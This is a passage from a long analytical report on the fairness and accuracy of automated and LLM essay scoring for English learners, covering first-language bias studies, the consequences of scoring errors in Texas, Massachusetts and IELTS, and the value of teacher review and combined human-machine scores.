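ETS could largely settle the matter by releasing the original scores, which would show whether the raters also ranked German speakers' essays above Korean speakers' within a band. The public collection contains only the bands. Gayed suggests an independent second rating of a sample instead. Until somebody does one of these, correcting the offset is risky. If half of the gap were real, a programme that added 0.3 to every Korean speaker's essay would give some writers marks they hadn't earned. It would also have to use the writer's first language to set the score, which a fair test is supposed to avoid.

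### Other systems, other offsets

Liu, Qi and Lu, whose comparison of GPT models was discussed earlier, also studied first-language effects in *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring* (2025). According to Gayed, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 TOEFL essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers and tested it on 880 others, 220 from each group. On average, the model scored all four groups higher than the raters did, with the largest gap for German speakers (SMD +0.29). Only the Spanish group's results met ETS's standards for machine scoring.

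Score compression can't explain the German result, because most of the German essays were strong and compression should have pulled their average down. So two models from different companies both shifted German writers' scores up, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Gayed's model.

The evidence is still limited. Liu, Qi and Lu trained and tested their model on the same eight questions and the same four languages, so their results may partly reflect the training essays. They also didn't compare language groups within each score band. The German test set contained only four low-scoring essays, and the model rated all four as medium.

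Research on this question is much older than LLMs. A bibliography by TIRF (2025), a foundation that supports research on English teaching, lists a 1999 paper by Jill Burstein and Martin Chodorow on scoring essays by non-native English speakers. But a test provider that replaces a feature-counting system with an LLM can't rely on the old system's fairness results, because the two can score the same essay differently.

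### English learners in American schools

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared children who were still learning English with their classmates. They used 541 essays that third and fourth graders in one American school district wrote in 2018 about national parks or crabs. English learners wrote roughly 216 of them. Professional raters gave each essay six marks, each from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30.

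Huang and Wilson tested three LLMs and a modern version of Page's Project Essay Grade (PEG), which now combines more than 800 features with a neural model. The LLMs did best when their instructions described the pupils' age group and included five scored essays. Even then, every system agreed less closely with the raters on the learners' essays. The table gives the QWK for the total score.

| System | English learners | Other pupils |
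|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the scoring is unfair, because QWK falls when a group's scores are close together, as it did for Gayed's German speakers. So Huang and Wilson also tested whether the squared errors were larger for learners, whether the gap between machine and human scores was larger for them, and whether being a learner still helped to predict that gap after controlling for the human score.

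PEG did badly on the first two measures. Its squared error was 6.3 higher for learners than for other pupils, and the gap between its scores and the raters' was 0.69 points wider. Once Huang and Wilson allowed for the human score, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A likely reason is that PEG is less accurate at the score levels where learners' essays are most common. That is still a problem for the learners, but PEG would be just as inaccurate on a native speaker's essay at that level.

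The LLMs' errors, by contrast, were about as large for learners as for other pupils, but a significant difference between the groups remained after allowing for the human score, much as in the invented example of Groups A and B. Huang and Wilson conclude that the LLMs' scoring is unfair in a subtler way.

The inequity is very small, however. Being a learner explained an extra 1.0 per cent of the variation in the gap for GPT-4o, 0.9 per cent for Gemini, 1.6 per cent for Claude and 0.6 per cent for PEG. PEG passed and Gemini failed, with a difference of 0.3 percentage points between them. The measure also doesn't show whether learners gained or lost, because Huang and Wilson define the gap as an absolute difference, which treats a mark two points too high the same as one two points too low.

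These LLMs were not told which writers were learning English, but they may be able to infer it. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could partly work out a writer's first-language background from the essay alone. Its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it identified them correctly. This may be because the model raised or lowered its standards for learners. But the essays in which a first language is easiest to spot probably also contain the most unusual errors, which could make them harder for any marker to score.

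### Changing the names in an essay

None of these studies can compare identical essays by writers with different first languages, because a writer's first language affects how they write. Researchers can, however, change a clue about the writer's background and keep the rest of the essay the same.

Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score?*, tested whether the names mentioned in essays by learners of Swedish affect automated scores. They chose seven essays that mentioned only one person's name, such as a friend's, and replaced it with each of 80 others, producing 560 versions. The names were Swedish, Finnish, Anglo-American or Arabic, with 20 in each group, half of them men's and half women's. A feature-based program and a Swedish version of BERT then assigned each version a CEFR level.

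The measure of fairness was equality of opportunity, which is based on the share of essays truly belonging at a level that the program puts there. If that share is lower for essays with Arabic names than for the rest, the program puts those essays at a disadvantage. The difference was zero for all four groups. BERT got six of the seven essays right whatever the name, and the feature-based program got one.

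This is good evidence that a single name didn't matter to BERT in those seven essays, but it doesn't show much more. The programs gave only a CEFR level, so a name could have slightly lowered an essay's score without changing its level. No essay was above B2, the fourth of the six levels. One of the programs got six essays in seven wrong, so its results are almost no evidence about fairness, and it didn't use names as a feature anyway.

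*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) raises another objection, that one name may be too weak a clue for a model to connect with a group of writers. That seems right for an essay about a best friend called Ahmed, since Swedish speakers also have friends called Ahmed. A more important limit is that names are only one possible source of bias. A model could ignore every name and still give lower scores to essays with sentence patterns common among Arabic speakers.

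Muñoz Sánchez later defended a doctoral thesis, *Fairness in the Age of Automation*, at the University of Gothenburg in November 2026. He concludes that systems for assigning CEFR levels seem to rely on the learner's language rather than on irrelevant clues, but that they perform far below what a high-stakes test would need. He worked mostly with Swedish, which has far fewer scored essays than English, so the TOEFL's engine may well be more accurate. His results still show that a system can pass a test for bias and be too inaccurate for high-stakes use.

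### If human raters are biased too

Defenders of machine scoring can reply that people are biased too, but the evidence is mixed. A study by Emilia Aldrin, described by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, gave 113 assessors the same Swedish text containing one of three names: a traditional Swedish name, an ethnically marked one or an Anglo-American one with particular social associations. Marks for language and style varied somewhat with the name, but the differences were not statistically significant. Earlier studies in other countries had found clearer effects. Aldrin suggested that her assessors may have barely noticed the name, or that many of them taught mixed classes and were less prone to stereotypes.

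On one trait, how well ideas were developed, the two human raters in Huang and Wilson's data were also 0.26 points further apart on learners' essays than on other pupils' essays, a larger difference than PEG's 0.13. Only 57 essays had two raters, so the 0.26 figure is uncertain.

The reply is reasonable, but it also undermines most of the evidence that machines are fair, because that evidence treats human scores as correct. Suppose raters mark every Arabic speaker's essay 0.3 points too low. A model trained on those raters' scores would make the same mistake, and a comparison at equal human scores would show no bias. A model that avoided the mistake would score the Arabic speakers 0.3 points above the raters, and the same comparison would show bias in their favour.

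These audits measure how far a machine's scores differ from human raters' scores, and the machine's scores could be the better ones. A third possible explanation for Gayed's results is therefore that the ETS raters scored East Asian writers slightly too generously or European writers too harshly, and the model was right. The data neither support this explanation nor rule it out.

Human bias is therefore a reason to check both human and automated scores. Researchers could have raters from several language backgrounds mark the same essays, or compare scores with evidence from outside the test, such as how well students later write on their courses. Either method would give them a standard that doesn't depend on one team's marking habits.

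Bias in a scoring model can do more damage than bias in one rater. A harsh or prejudiced rater affects only the essays she reads, and the next test taker may get a different rater. A model biased against Korean speakers lowers all their scores by the same amount, even if they retake the test.

A machine's bias, however, is much easier to find than a human rater's. Aldrin needed 113 people to mark one text under three names. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues could run 560 versions through two programs, and Gayed could score 12,100 essays without a rater getting tired or guessing the purpose of the study.

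Not every testing company has published such checks before using its results as evidence. LanguageCert, which sells English tests, divides the validation of its automated writing scorer into phases and leaves fairness between groups to the third. Its first report says it isn't a complete evaluation. *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026) reports that speakers at a Pearson summit on university admissions said universities should expect openness about how a test uses AI. Universities could start by asking for automated scores by first language, compared among essays with the same human mark.

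## What happens to a learner when the score is wrong?

A wrong score harms learners most when their writing is close to the cut score, where an error of half a point can mean losing a university place or spending a year in the wrong class.

### A learner just above the cut

Suppose a university requires a writing score of 4.0, and a learner's true score, the average she would get over a great many essays and raters, is 4.2. She deserves to get in, but any single score will differ from 4.2 by some amount. If her scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off is 0.4 standard deviations below her true score, and she will fail about 35 per cent of the time.

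If the system also marks her language group down by 0.15, her scores centre on 4.05 and she fails 46 per cent of the time. That adds 115 failures for every 1,000 learners like her. A markdown of 0.15 is about the size of the gap that real differences did not explain in the medium band of Gayed's TOEFL data.

| True score | Chance of failing | Chance of failing if marked down by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
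| 3.5 | 84.1% | 90.3% |
| 3.8 | 65.5% | 75.8% |
| 4.2 | 34.5% | 46.0% |
| 4.5 | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| 5.0 | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The learners in the first two rows should fail, so a scoring mistake for them means passing. A learner with a true score of 3.8 is admitted about a third of the time.

Real errors don't follow the curve exactly, because scores stop at 5 and compression tends to lower strong writers' scores. If the test rounds to half points, anything from 3.75 up counts as a 4.0. The learner at 4.2 then fails only 18 per cent of the time, or 27 per cent with the offset, but the learner at 3.8 passes more than half the time.

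Human raters also make errors of this size. On a scale where learners' scores have a standard deviation of 1, such an error corresponds to a reliability of 0.75. Attali and Burstein found lower reliability than that from one essay to another, for both e-rater and human raters. Two people judging a single essay could easily fail this learner as often as a program would.

She can take the test again. If her errors on the two days are independent, her chance of failing twice is 12 per cent, or 21 per cent with the offset. Retaking the test helps her only if she can pay for it and get the result before the deadline. It also helps the learner at 3.8, who has a 57 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

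### Class placement and English support at school

Mistakes in class placement are the easiest to undo. A learner whose score is too low sits through grammar she already knows, and one whose score is too high can't follow the lesson. A teacher will often notice within a few weeks and can move the learner if another class has room. At a college that charges by the level, a learner placed too low also pays for a course she didn't need.

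A wrong score is harder to reverse when it affects whether a pupil can leave English support at school. Texas classifies about a quarter of its pupils as still learning English, and they take a state test called TELPAS each spring. According to The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English*, pupils must keep taking it until they reach the top level, Advanced High, in at least three of its four parts and the next level down in the other. Before 2024 they needed the top level in all four, so one low mark was enough to hold them back for another year. Pupils who don't pass often stay in remedial English, which can crowd out electives and the advanced courses that help with college applications.

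A score that is too high takes away support that a pupil still needs. Researchers have approximated the effect of a small scoring error by comparing pupils who just met the criteria for leaving support with pupils who just missed them. The two groups are nearly identical, so any later difference between them probably comes from the decision to end or continue support.

*Effects of English Learner Reclassification Policies on Academic Trajectories* reports that, in California's two largest school districts, moving pupils at the threshold out of English learner status mostly made no difference to their later test scores or to whether they graduated on time. In *The impact of English Learner reclassification on high school reading*, Johnson (2020) studied pupils who left support in eighth grade in one large Californian district. She found no significant effect on their state English scores over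 the next three years, but a fairly large negative effect on their reading scores on the SAT, a college admission test.

The results were worse where the threshold was too low. California made its criteria stricter in 2006–07, after teachers and administrators complained that some pupils were struggling without support. *The Effects of Changing Test-Based Policies for Reclassifying English Learners* estimates that, among Latino high-school students in Los Angeles, the change improved later English achievement by 0.18 standard deviations and raised graduation by 11 percentage points. A small scoring error near the threshold may therefore have little effect on the average pupil's test results if the threshold is well placed, but can affect whether she finishes school if it is not. These studies looked at criteria that combine several tests, so they can't isolate the effect of a wrong essay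 score.

Many pupils can score close to a cut score. Pearson's *Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS) Standard Setting Report* (2023) describes how state officials, when setting the cut scores for the second-grade writing test, lowered the boundary between the bottom two levels from 11 points to 8, out of a maximum of 30. The share of children in the bottom level fell from 62 to 38 per cent. A scoring engine that was three points too harsh would put roughly a quarter of the children back in the bottom level.

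### The fall in TELPAS speaking scores

The best-known complaint about machine scoring of English learners concerns speaking. In the four years before 2018, about half of the Texas pupils who took TELPAS in grades 4 to 12 got the top speaking score. Since then, only about 10 per cent have got it each year, according to the Tribune's analysis.

Texas introduced automated scoring of speaking in 2018, but it changed the test at the same time. Teachers used to talk to each pupil, or fill in a rubric from what they had heard over the year. Now pupils speak into a microphone, and a top-scoring answer must last 45 to 90 seconds and use academic language suited to the pupil's grade. In reply to the Tribune, the state education agency said that results often shift when a state begins to assess everyone in a standardised way, and that speaking and writing are inherently harder than listening and reading.

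The share of top scores fell from a half to a tenth, perhaps because the engine is too harsh, the new tasks are harder, or the teachers were too generous before. The rescoring results give some reason to doubt that the engine caused most of the fall. When people rescored speaking tests at a school's request, they raised 13 per cent of the scores in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023. If harsh scoring alone had caused the fall, they should have raised far more, particularly since schools choose which tests to send.

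Some districts had much more success with rescoring. Spring Branch sent in more than 800 speaking tests in 2022, and over a third of the scores went up, as did about half of those it sent the next year. Statewide, the engine had given the original score on more than 95 per cent of the tests that improved. A human rescorer applies the same rubric to the same recording, so rescoring can't show whether the new tasks are a fair sample of how a child speaks. A better test would be to have the same pupils take both the old and new assessments, with trained people scoring both.

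The drop in speaking scores is not evidence about essay scoring, because the automated system began scoring TELPAS writing only in 2023, five years later.

### Graduation

Texas pupils also take state exams called STAAR. English learners take the reading and English exams with everyone else, but these are not second-language tests. At one Dallas high school in 2025, 22 of the 59 tests the district sent for rescoring received higher scores, and seven pupils went from failing their English exam to passing it. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), some of them would now avoid remedial English. One could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, one had room for another advanced class, and one moved to a simpler route to graduation.

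A pupil who fails because of a scoring error can usually retake the exam, but she can't get back the summer she spent believing she had failed, or the class she dropped for remedial work. The loss is greatest for someone in her last year. In Minnesota in 2000, the state's scoring contractor wrongly failed 7,930 pupils on a basic mathematics test, and schools withheld diplomas from 54 seniors. *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* (Bowman, 2000) reports that the state gave the contractor another year. The same harm could come from an essay test that pupils must pass to graduate.

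A pupil who passes with too high a score gets her diploma and will probably keep it. The harm comes later, if she starts a job or a college course that needs better English than she has.

### University places, visas and jobs

An applicant whose score is too low may lose her offer, pay for another test or have to take a preparatory English course first. If the deadline passes before her score is corrected, she can lose a year. An applicant whose score is too high pays for a degree that she may not be able to follow, and her university may find out only once she is in class. Times Higher Education's *IELTS test provider fined £875,000 over marking failures* mentions that in December 2025 Ofqual fined Pearson £750,000 for allowing malpractice in its English test. Universities had noticed that some students' English didn't match their scores. The cause was cheating rather than bad marking, but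 a student whose essay a machine scores too high starts her degree with much the same problem.

The fullest record of how wrong language scores affect people comes from IELTS listening and reading tests, not essays. Between August 2023 and September 2025, software made mistakes in marking the on-screen versions of these papers, which have fixed answer keys. Ofqual found that 62,794 learners got incorrect results across 7.7 million tests. The overall score was wrong for 21,717 of them, nearly always by half a band on the nine-band scale.

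IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026) reports that 20,602 overall scores went up after correction and 1,115 went down. Of the 1,108 affected tests taken for British visas, 279 changed CEFR level, and in four cases the error affected whether the person was eligible. All four people retook the test and met the requirement. IELTS also upheld 19 complaints about missed opportunities.

Those numbers are low, but they include only people who could be traced. Anyone who paid for another test, settled for a less demanding university or gave up on moving abroad would be missing unless they complained. *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* (Camden, 2026) reports that Ofqual found no evidence of wider material harm but acknowledged the limits of the data. Corrections also came late, because Cambridge English, which ran the marking, discovered the fault in September 2025, two years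 after the first affected candidates had taken their tests.

Employers' use of scores is the hardest to trace because few of them publish it. An applicant whose score is too low may never learn why she wasn't invited to an interview, and by the time she has a better score the job is gone. A score that is too high can put someone on a hospital ward or a telephone helpline before her English is good enough for the work. Her employer can retrain her, but some patients and callers get worse help in the meantime.

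### What the Texas rescoring figures mean

The largest set of disputed machine scores comes from the STAAR reading and English exams. In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, Menchaca (2026) gives the number of requests to rescore written answers each spring.

| Spring | Rescoring requests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores after people reviewed them. Machines had originally given 58 per cent of those scores, and humans 42 per cent.

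Districts send in the answers that look under-marked, so the share of scores that went up, 21 per cent (13,300 of 64,489), is higher than it would be for an ordinary batch and shouldn't be read as the overall error rate. The share also depends on how selective districts are. In 2025, when they made a third as many requests, about 28 per cent had led to a higher score by the end of July.

Dividing by all the test takers has the opposite problem. More than 3.2 million pupils took the reading exam in 2026, and less than 0.5 per cent of the open-ended answers changed, according to the summary of Menchaca's article in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). That figure would equal the error rate only if every unchallenged score was correct.

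Rescoring would raise some marks even if nobody had made a mistake. Suppose that two careful raters give the same score to 60 per cent of answers, and that the second gives a higher score to 20 per cent and a lower score to 20 per cent. Because Texas doesn't allow a review to lower a score, rescoring would raise a fifth of the marks and leave the rest unchanged. The figures therefore provide no information about scores that were too high.

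The split between machines and humans is just as hard to interpret. People score about a quarter of the answers but had scored 42 per cent of those whose scores went up, which makes the human scores look worse. However, the engine passes some of the difficult answers to people, so the two groups of answers aren't alike. The published figures also omit how many of the 64,489 disputed answers machines had scored. Disputed machine scores were less likely to go up than disputed human ones if machines had scored more than 58 per cent of those answers, and more likely if they had scored less.

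To measure the error rate, Texas would need to draw a random sample of all the answers, including those that no school complained about. Two or more trained raters would score each answer without seeing the first score, and the state would count how often the first score was higher or lower than theirs. It would then have to report how many pupils were placed on the wrong side of a cut score, with separate figures for English learners, because the published totals don't list them separately.

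Some of the complaints are hard to explain as ordinary disagreement between raters. In 2025 Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 per cent received higher scores. In nearly 40 per cent of cases the score rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Two trained raters might often differ by one point, but a four-point difference suggests that something failed. The state told another district that such discrepancies come from the variability of judging writing, not from automated scoring as such, but that doesn't explain a jump of that size.

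A Texas appeals court rejected the districts' lawsuit over the ratings that schools get from these exams. Its chief justice wrote that rescoring can show whether the machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is correct for a single answer with two marks, but it would be much less persuasive if several people had rated each answer in a random sample. Neither the districts nor the state included such a sample in the figures they argued over.

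Technical faults can also produce wrong scores. In Massachusetts in 2025, one affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's school exams. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher in Lowell noticed that three pupils' marks didn't fit their essays. One essay had been given zero out of seven, and a district official re-marked it as a six. People were already re-marking a tenth of the essays as a check, but the state learned of the fault only after the teacher spoke up.

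### Who can get a score changed

In Texas, parents and school districts can both ask for a rescore, which costs $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. The principal of the Dallas high school said that his pupils' families, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk the $50, so in practice these pupils depend on the district to ask. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025 and 65 per cent stayed the same, which at $50 each comes to about $176,000. In a district that doesn't want to spend that much, a pupil whose family doesn't ask for a rescore keeps the wrong mark.

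The fee is large compared with the cost of marking by hand. Texas estimates that using only human markers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, or about $5 to $6 for each pupil who took the reading exam in 2026. The state automatically rescores longer written answers for free when a pupil is one point short of the next level. That is a sensible use of limited human hours, and one district responded by paying for rescores for pupils who were two points short.

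Someone also needs to see or hear what the learner produced to judge whether the score is wrong. Texas schools can read their pupils' STAAR answers online, but for years they had no easy access to the TELPAS recordings, so teachers had to guess which speaking scores to dispute. Fewer than 1 per cent of TELPAS tests were sent for rescoring. The state promised easier access from the 2024–25 school year.

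Appeals are also slow. Rescored STAAR results arrive weeks after the school year ends, when schools may already have planned next year's classes.

A review reaches more pupils when it doesn't depend on a parent paying $50 or a district challenging a score. In 2026, Texas officials searched more than 1.6 million exams for typed answers of a word or phrase that deserved credit but hadn't matched the scoring rules, such as "ferst" for "first". The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 pupils gained points. The essay engine hadn't scored any of these answers, and the total is separate from the 13,300 above.

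### What learners write, and whether they believe the mark

Learners adapt to whatever earns marks. Edith Treviño, a former specialist in English teaching who now coaches pupils for TELPAS, told the Tribune that "Children are not supposed to answer like regular people" on the speaking test. She compared some of its questions to being asked to identify an orange, which a person would naturally answer in one word, not 45 seconds of academic English. She also worries that the engine penalises an accent or an occasional word from the child's first language. Treviño works with pupils who have trouble passing, so she sees the worst cases. The length requirement would also have the same effect if a person did the scoring.

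The templates that PTE candidates memorise are better evidence that scoring changes writing, but the same templates circulate for tests with human examiners. Automated scoring makes memorising more tempting because it applies the same rule to every essay. If learners find out that a padded paragraph gains half a point, they can all use it until the company changes the system. Memorising that paragraph leaves them less time to learn to write their own.

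A wrong mark can also affect how a learner sees herself. Texas educators say that children who speak English well but keep failing TELPAS come to believe that they can't speak it well. This is plausible, but it rests on the educators' testimony rather than on measurement. One Dallas pupil said "I knew I should have passed" on hearing that the exam score had gone up.

Trust has suffered among Texas school leaders. The Dallas superintendent said one bad year might be an outlier, but she considered two a pattern. In Alpine, a small district in West Texas, about 37 per cent of the 79 tests submitted for rescoring received higher scores, and the superintendent wondered how many families had received wrong results in earlier years. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that the growing number of requests is a sign of a trust problem, whether a person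 or a machine gave the score.

Learners can also trust a wrong score too much. Tuoi Tre News' *IELTS adjusts scores for multiple test takers in Vietnam* describes a candidate who took the test in May 2024 and got 7.0 for reading, well below what he expected. He doubted the score but assumed the system couldn't be wrong. More than a year later, IELTS wrote to him about the fault, and he looked up his result and found it was now 8.5.

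## Does keeping a teacher in the loop help?

A teacher can either mark the essay independently, so that the final score combines hers with the machine's, or review the machine's score and decide whether to change it. Independent marking usually makes scores more reliable. Reviewing, which is what schools usually mean by keeping a teacher in the loop, is a weaker safeguard because teachers who see a wrong score often correct only part of the error.

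### What a teacher knows about the learner

A teacher has usually set the task, taught the lessons before it and read the learner's earlier work. She can see that a clumsy conditional is the learner's first attempt at one, or that a flawless paragraph is unlike his earlier writing. She therefore has some chance of recognising an essay that an LLM wrote. The GRE raters who gave good marks to GPT-4o's essays had no earlier work to compare them with.

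Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) ended an experiment on 1,339 Greek teachers with an open question. Three in four of the comments with reservations about machine marking were about a machine's inability to take a pupil's circumstances into account. One teacher asked how a machine would know that a pupil had missed lessons through illness. Another asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year.

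A teacher who raises that child's mark may be doing the right thing, but the next teacher can no longer tell from the mark how well the child writes. Knowing the learner also allows prejudice to affect the mark. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) reviews evidence that teachers' marks vary with a student's race or gender and that earlier experience of a student influences later marks. Markers have also judged differently before and after lunch, and less consistently after marking many papers without a break. Hiding students' names removes some of the bias, but it also keeps the teacher from using their knowledge of the learner, which was the reason for involving them.

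It isn't yet clear whether using AI reduces or increases teachers' favouritism in marking. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) is a registered trial in which teachers mark identical work under different pupils' names, some with an AI tool and some without. It was planned to run until July 2026.

Teachers also disagree with one another, so a teacher's correction is not always an improvement. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams* (2026) compared LLMs with pairs of human graders on essays marked from 0 to 27. Most models' errors were fairly small, and often no larger than the differences between the two graders. But GPT-4.1 scored the twelfth-grade essays 4.68 points too high on average, when the human average was about 14, and human disagreement can excuse an error of only about a point.

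A classroom mark is partly a message to one learner, so a teacher's knowledge of that learner is a good reason to leave classroom marking to the teacher. This doesn't justify putting human raters back on every TOEFL essay, because those raters don't know the test takers either.

### Noticing a score that makes no sense

The clearest example of a teacher catching a machine's mistake is the Massachusetts fault of 2025, which was discovered when the teacher in Lowell reported three odd scores in mid-July. One was a zero that should have been a six, and the other two were off by one and two points.

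The teacher could do this because Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, the state's contractor, Cognia, then had the affected essays rescored, and the state said the problem was resolved by early August. The state also said the error affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, which is inconsistent with the total of 1,400 essays, an average of almost ten per district.

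The official check should have had a good chance of finding the fault first. The state education department's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025) explains that the 10 per cent human check covers grades 3 to 8, where a machine gives the first score. In grade 10, every essay gets one machine score and one human score. If all the faulty scores were in grades 3 to 8 and the 10 per cent was a random sample, people would have re-marked about 140 of the faulty essays.

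In a sample of tens of thousands, 140 bad scores would barely change the average agreement between human and machine scores, which may be why nobody reported a problem. Lowell's assistant superintendent, who re-marked the three essays, suggested that the 90–10 split might not include enough human scoring for high-stakes results. A bigger sample would help, and so would a rule that someone must investigate every gap of four points or more.

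A teacher is much better at noticing an absurd score than a slightly unfair one. Errors of one or two points on a seven-point scale look like ordinary disagreement, and the Lowell teacher might not have reported them without the zero. A consistent markdown of 0.15 points for Korean speakers would be invisible in a class of 25. If the gaps between the machine's scores and the teacher's have a standard deviation of 0.7, she would have to mark about 84 essays by Korean speakers herself to detect it, according to the formula from Kucia and colleagues' data.

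### Turning a mark into teaching

A learner who receives a score also needs to know how to improve, and a teacher can go through the essay with her. In Brazil, an AI platform handled the basic elements of feedback on practice essays, and teachers spent more time discussing writing with students one-on-one, according to J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty policies. Students wrote more and scored higher on the national college admission exam. The state of Espírito Santo adopted the platform in all its schools and rose from 11th to first in the national writing rankings, though a state's ranking can change for other reasons.

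This is good evidence for keeping teachers in the classroom, but it doesn't show that they need to check the scores. The Brazilian teachers helped by talking to students about their writing while software did the routine work. The students were also mostly writing in their first language.

Learners may want a teacher to read their work. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), one teacher describes asking students whether an AI could grade everything they wrote. They all said no, because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions. They did like the idea of getting an automatic grade on a draft before handing it in. Other students brought AI grades to their teachers and asked whether the grades were accurate.

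A teacher who passes on the machine's comments under her own name gives students neither of these things. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, argues that students come to a university partly for their instructors' expertise and lose it when an instructor barely engages with AI-drafted feedback. He attributes the temptation to workload, since reading 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words on each comes to 85,000 words, about the length of a novel. In EdSurge's *I built an AI grading tool*, an engineering teacher says he removed a feature that let his tool return a grade and comment before he had reviewed them.

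University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes a system that drafts comments for teaching assistants, who can accept, edit or reject each one. Researchers tested it in a randomised study with 354 economics students and 11 assistants. They measured the quality of the feedback, so even a clear success wouldn't show whether a school's assistants would catch a wrong score.

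### Answering for the decision

If a learner disputes a classroom mark, the teacher can explain it, reread the essay and change the grade. A chatbot can also explain a mark, but nobody can hold it responsible if the explanation is wrong. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* repeats that a machine may not be the sole marker in the qualifications Ofqual regulates. It also argues that policy should consider ethical and social concerns as well as the technology.

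Making a teacher responsible for a mark protects the learner only if the teacher has the time and authority to correct it. If a school gives a teacher 90 draft marks and ten minutes to approve them, she will take the blame for errors she had no real chance of finding. The learner might be better off if the school admitted that a machine had set the mark, because the learner would then know to ask for a human review.

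British universities have started to run into this difficulty. Jisc, which supports technology in UK universities and colleges, ran a trial of AI marking tools in which a person had to oversee every use. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that oversight was harder to arrange than it first appears, and that academics may not save any time. If they don't, an institution that bought the tools to save time would have a reason to let the oversight lapse.

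### Combining human and machine scores

The statistical case for using both is that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose a human rater's errors have a variance of 0.3 and a machine's have a variance of 0.6. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the two scores has an error variance of (0.3 + 0.6) / 4, or 0.225, which is lower than either rater's alone. The general formula is

error variance of the average = (h + m + 2c) / 4

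where h and m are the human's and the machine's error variances and c is their covariance, which shows how far they tend to make the same mistake on the same essay. If c is zero, adding the machine improves on the human rater as long as m is less than three times h. If c is 0.2 in this example, the average has an error variance of 0.325, and the human rater would have done better alone.

A machine trained on human scores could easily make some of the same mistakes as its raters, such as giving too much credit for length. The benefit of combining its score with a teacher's therefore depends on how much their mistakes differ, as well as on how accurate each score is.

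*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) tested combinations of human and LLM scores on second-language writing. Thirty American college students learning Mandarin each wrote two stories and two email replies for tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which high-school students take for college credit. Two trained exam raters and seven LLMs, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

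The method in the title splits the variation in scores into parts. Some comes from real differences between learners, and the rest from other sources, such as learners doing better on one task than another, or raters ranking the same learners differently. Song and colleagues used these parts to estimate how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of tasks and raters.

| What the score is based on | Human raters | LLMs |
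|---|---|---|
| One story, one rater | 0.566 | 0.392 |
| One email, one rater | 0.535 | 0.289 |
| Two stories, two raters | 0.755 | 0.646 |
| Two emails, two raters | 0.719 | 0.514 |
| Two stories and two emails, two raters | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The human raters were more reliable in every row. Replacing one of three LLMs with a person also raised reliability, especially for emails. This shows that a trained person improves machine scoring, but not that a machine is as useful as a second trained person.

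Adding a second LLM didn't always improve reliability. For emails, a person and two LLMs were less reliable than a person and one LLM. Song and colleagues explain that each rater counted equally, so adding the second LLM cut the person's share of the score from a half to a third.

That dilution makes the score less accurate when the LLMs make the same mistakes. If each LLM's error variance is 0.6 and the covariance between the two LLMs' errors is 0.5, adding the second LLM to the example above raises the score's error variance from 0.225 to 0.278. There is evidence that LLMs do share mistakes. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of academic English by L2 graduate students, the LLMs agreed with one another much more than with people. A programme that adds several LLMs to one human rater should therefore set the human rater's share of the score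 in advance.

Song and colleagues' figures also show that a second opinion may not be the best use of the money. By their estimates of the variation, one email marked by one person has a reliability of about 0.53. Having a second person mark the same email raises it to about 0.58, but having one person mark a second email by the same learner raises it to about 0.67. Much of the uncertainty is about how well the learner would do on a different task, which re-marking the same email cannot reduce.

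The study included only 30 students, and newer LLMs have replaced all seven it tested. The human raters were trained and used official scoring guidelines, so a busy classroom teacher might not match their 0.81.

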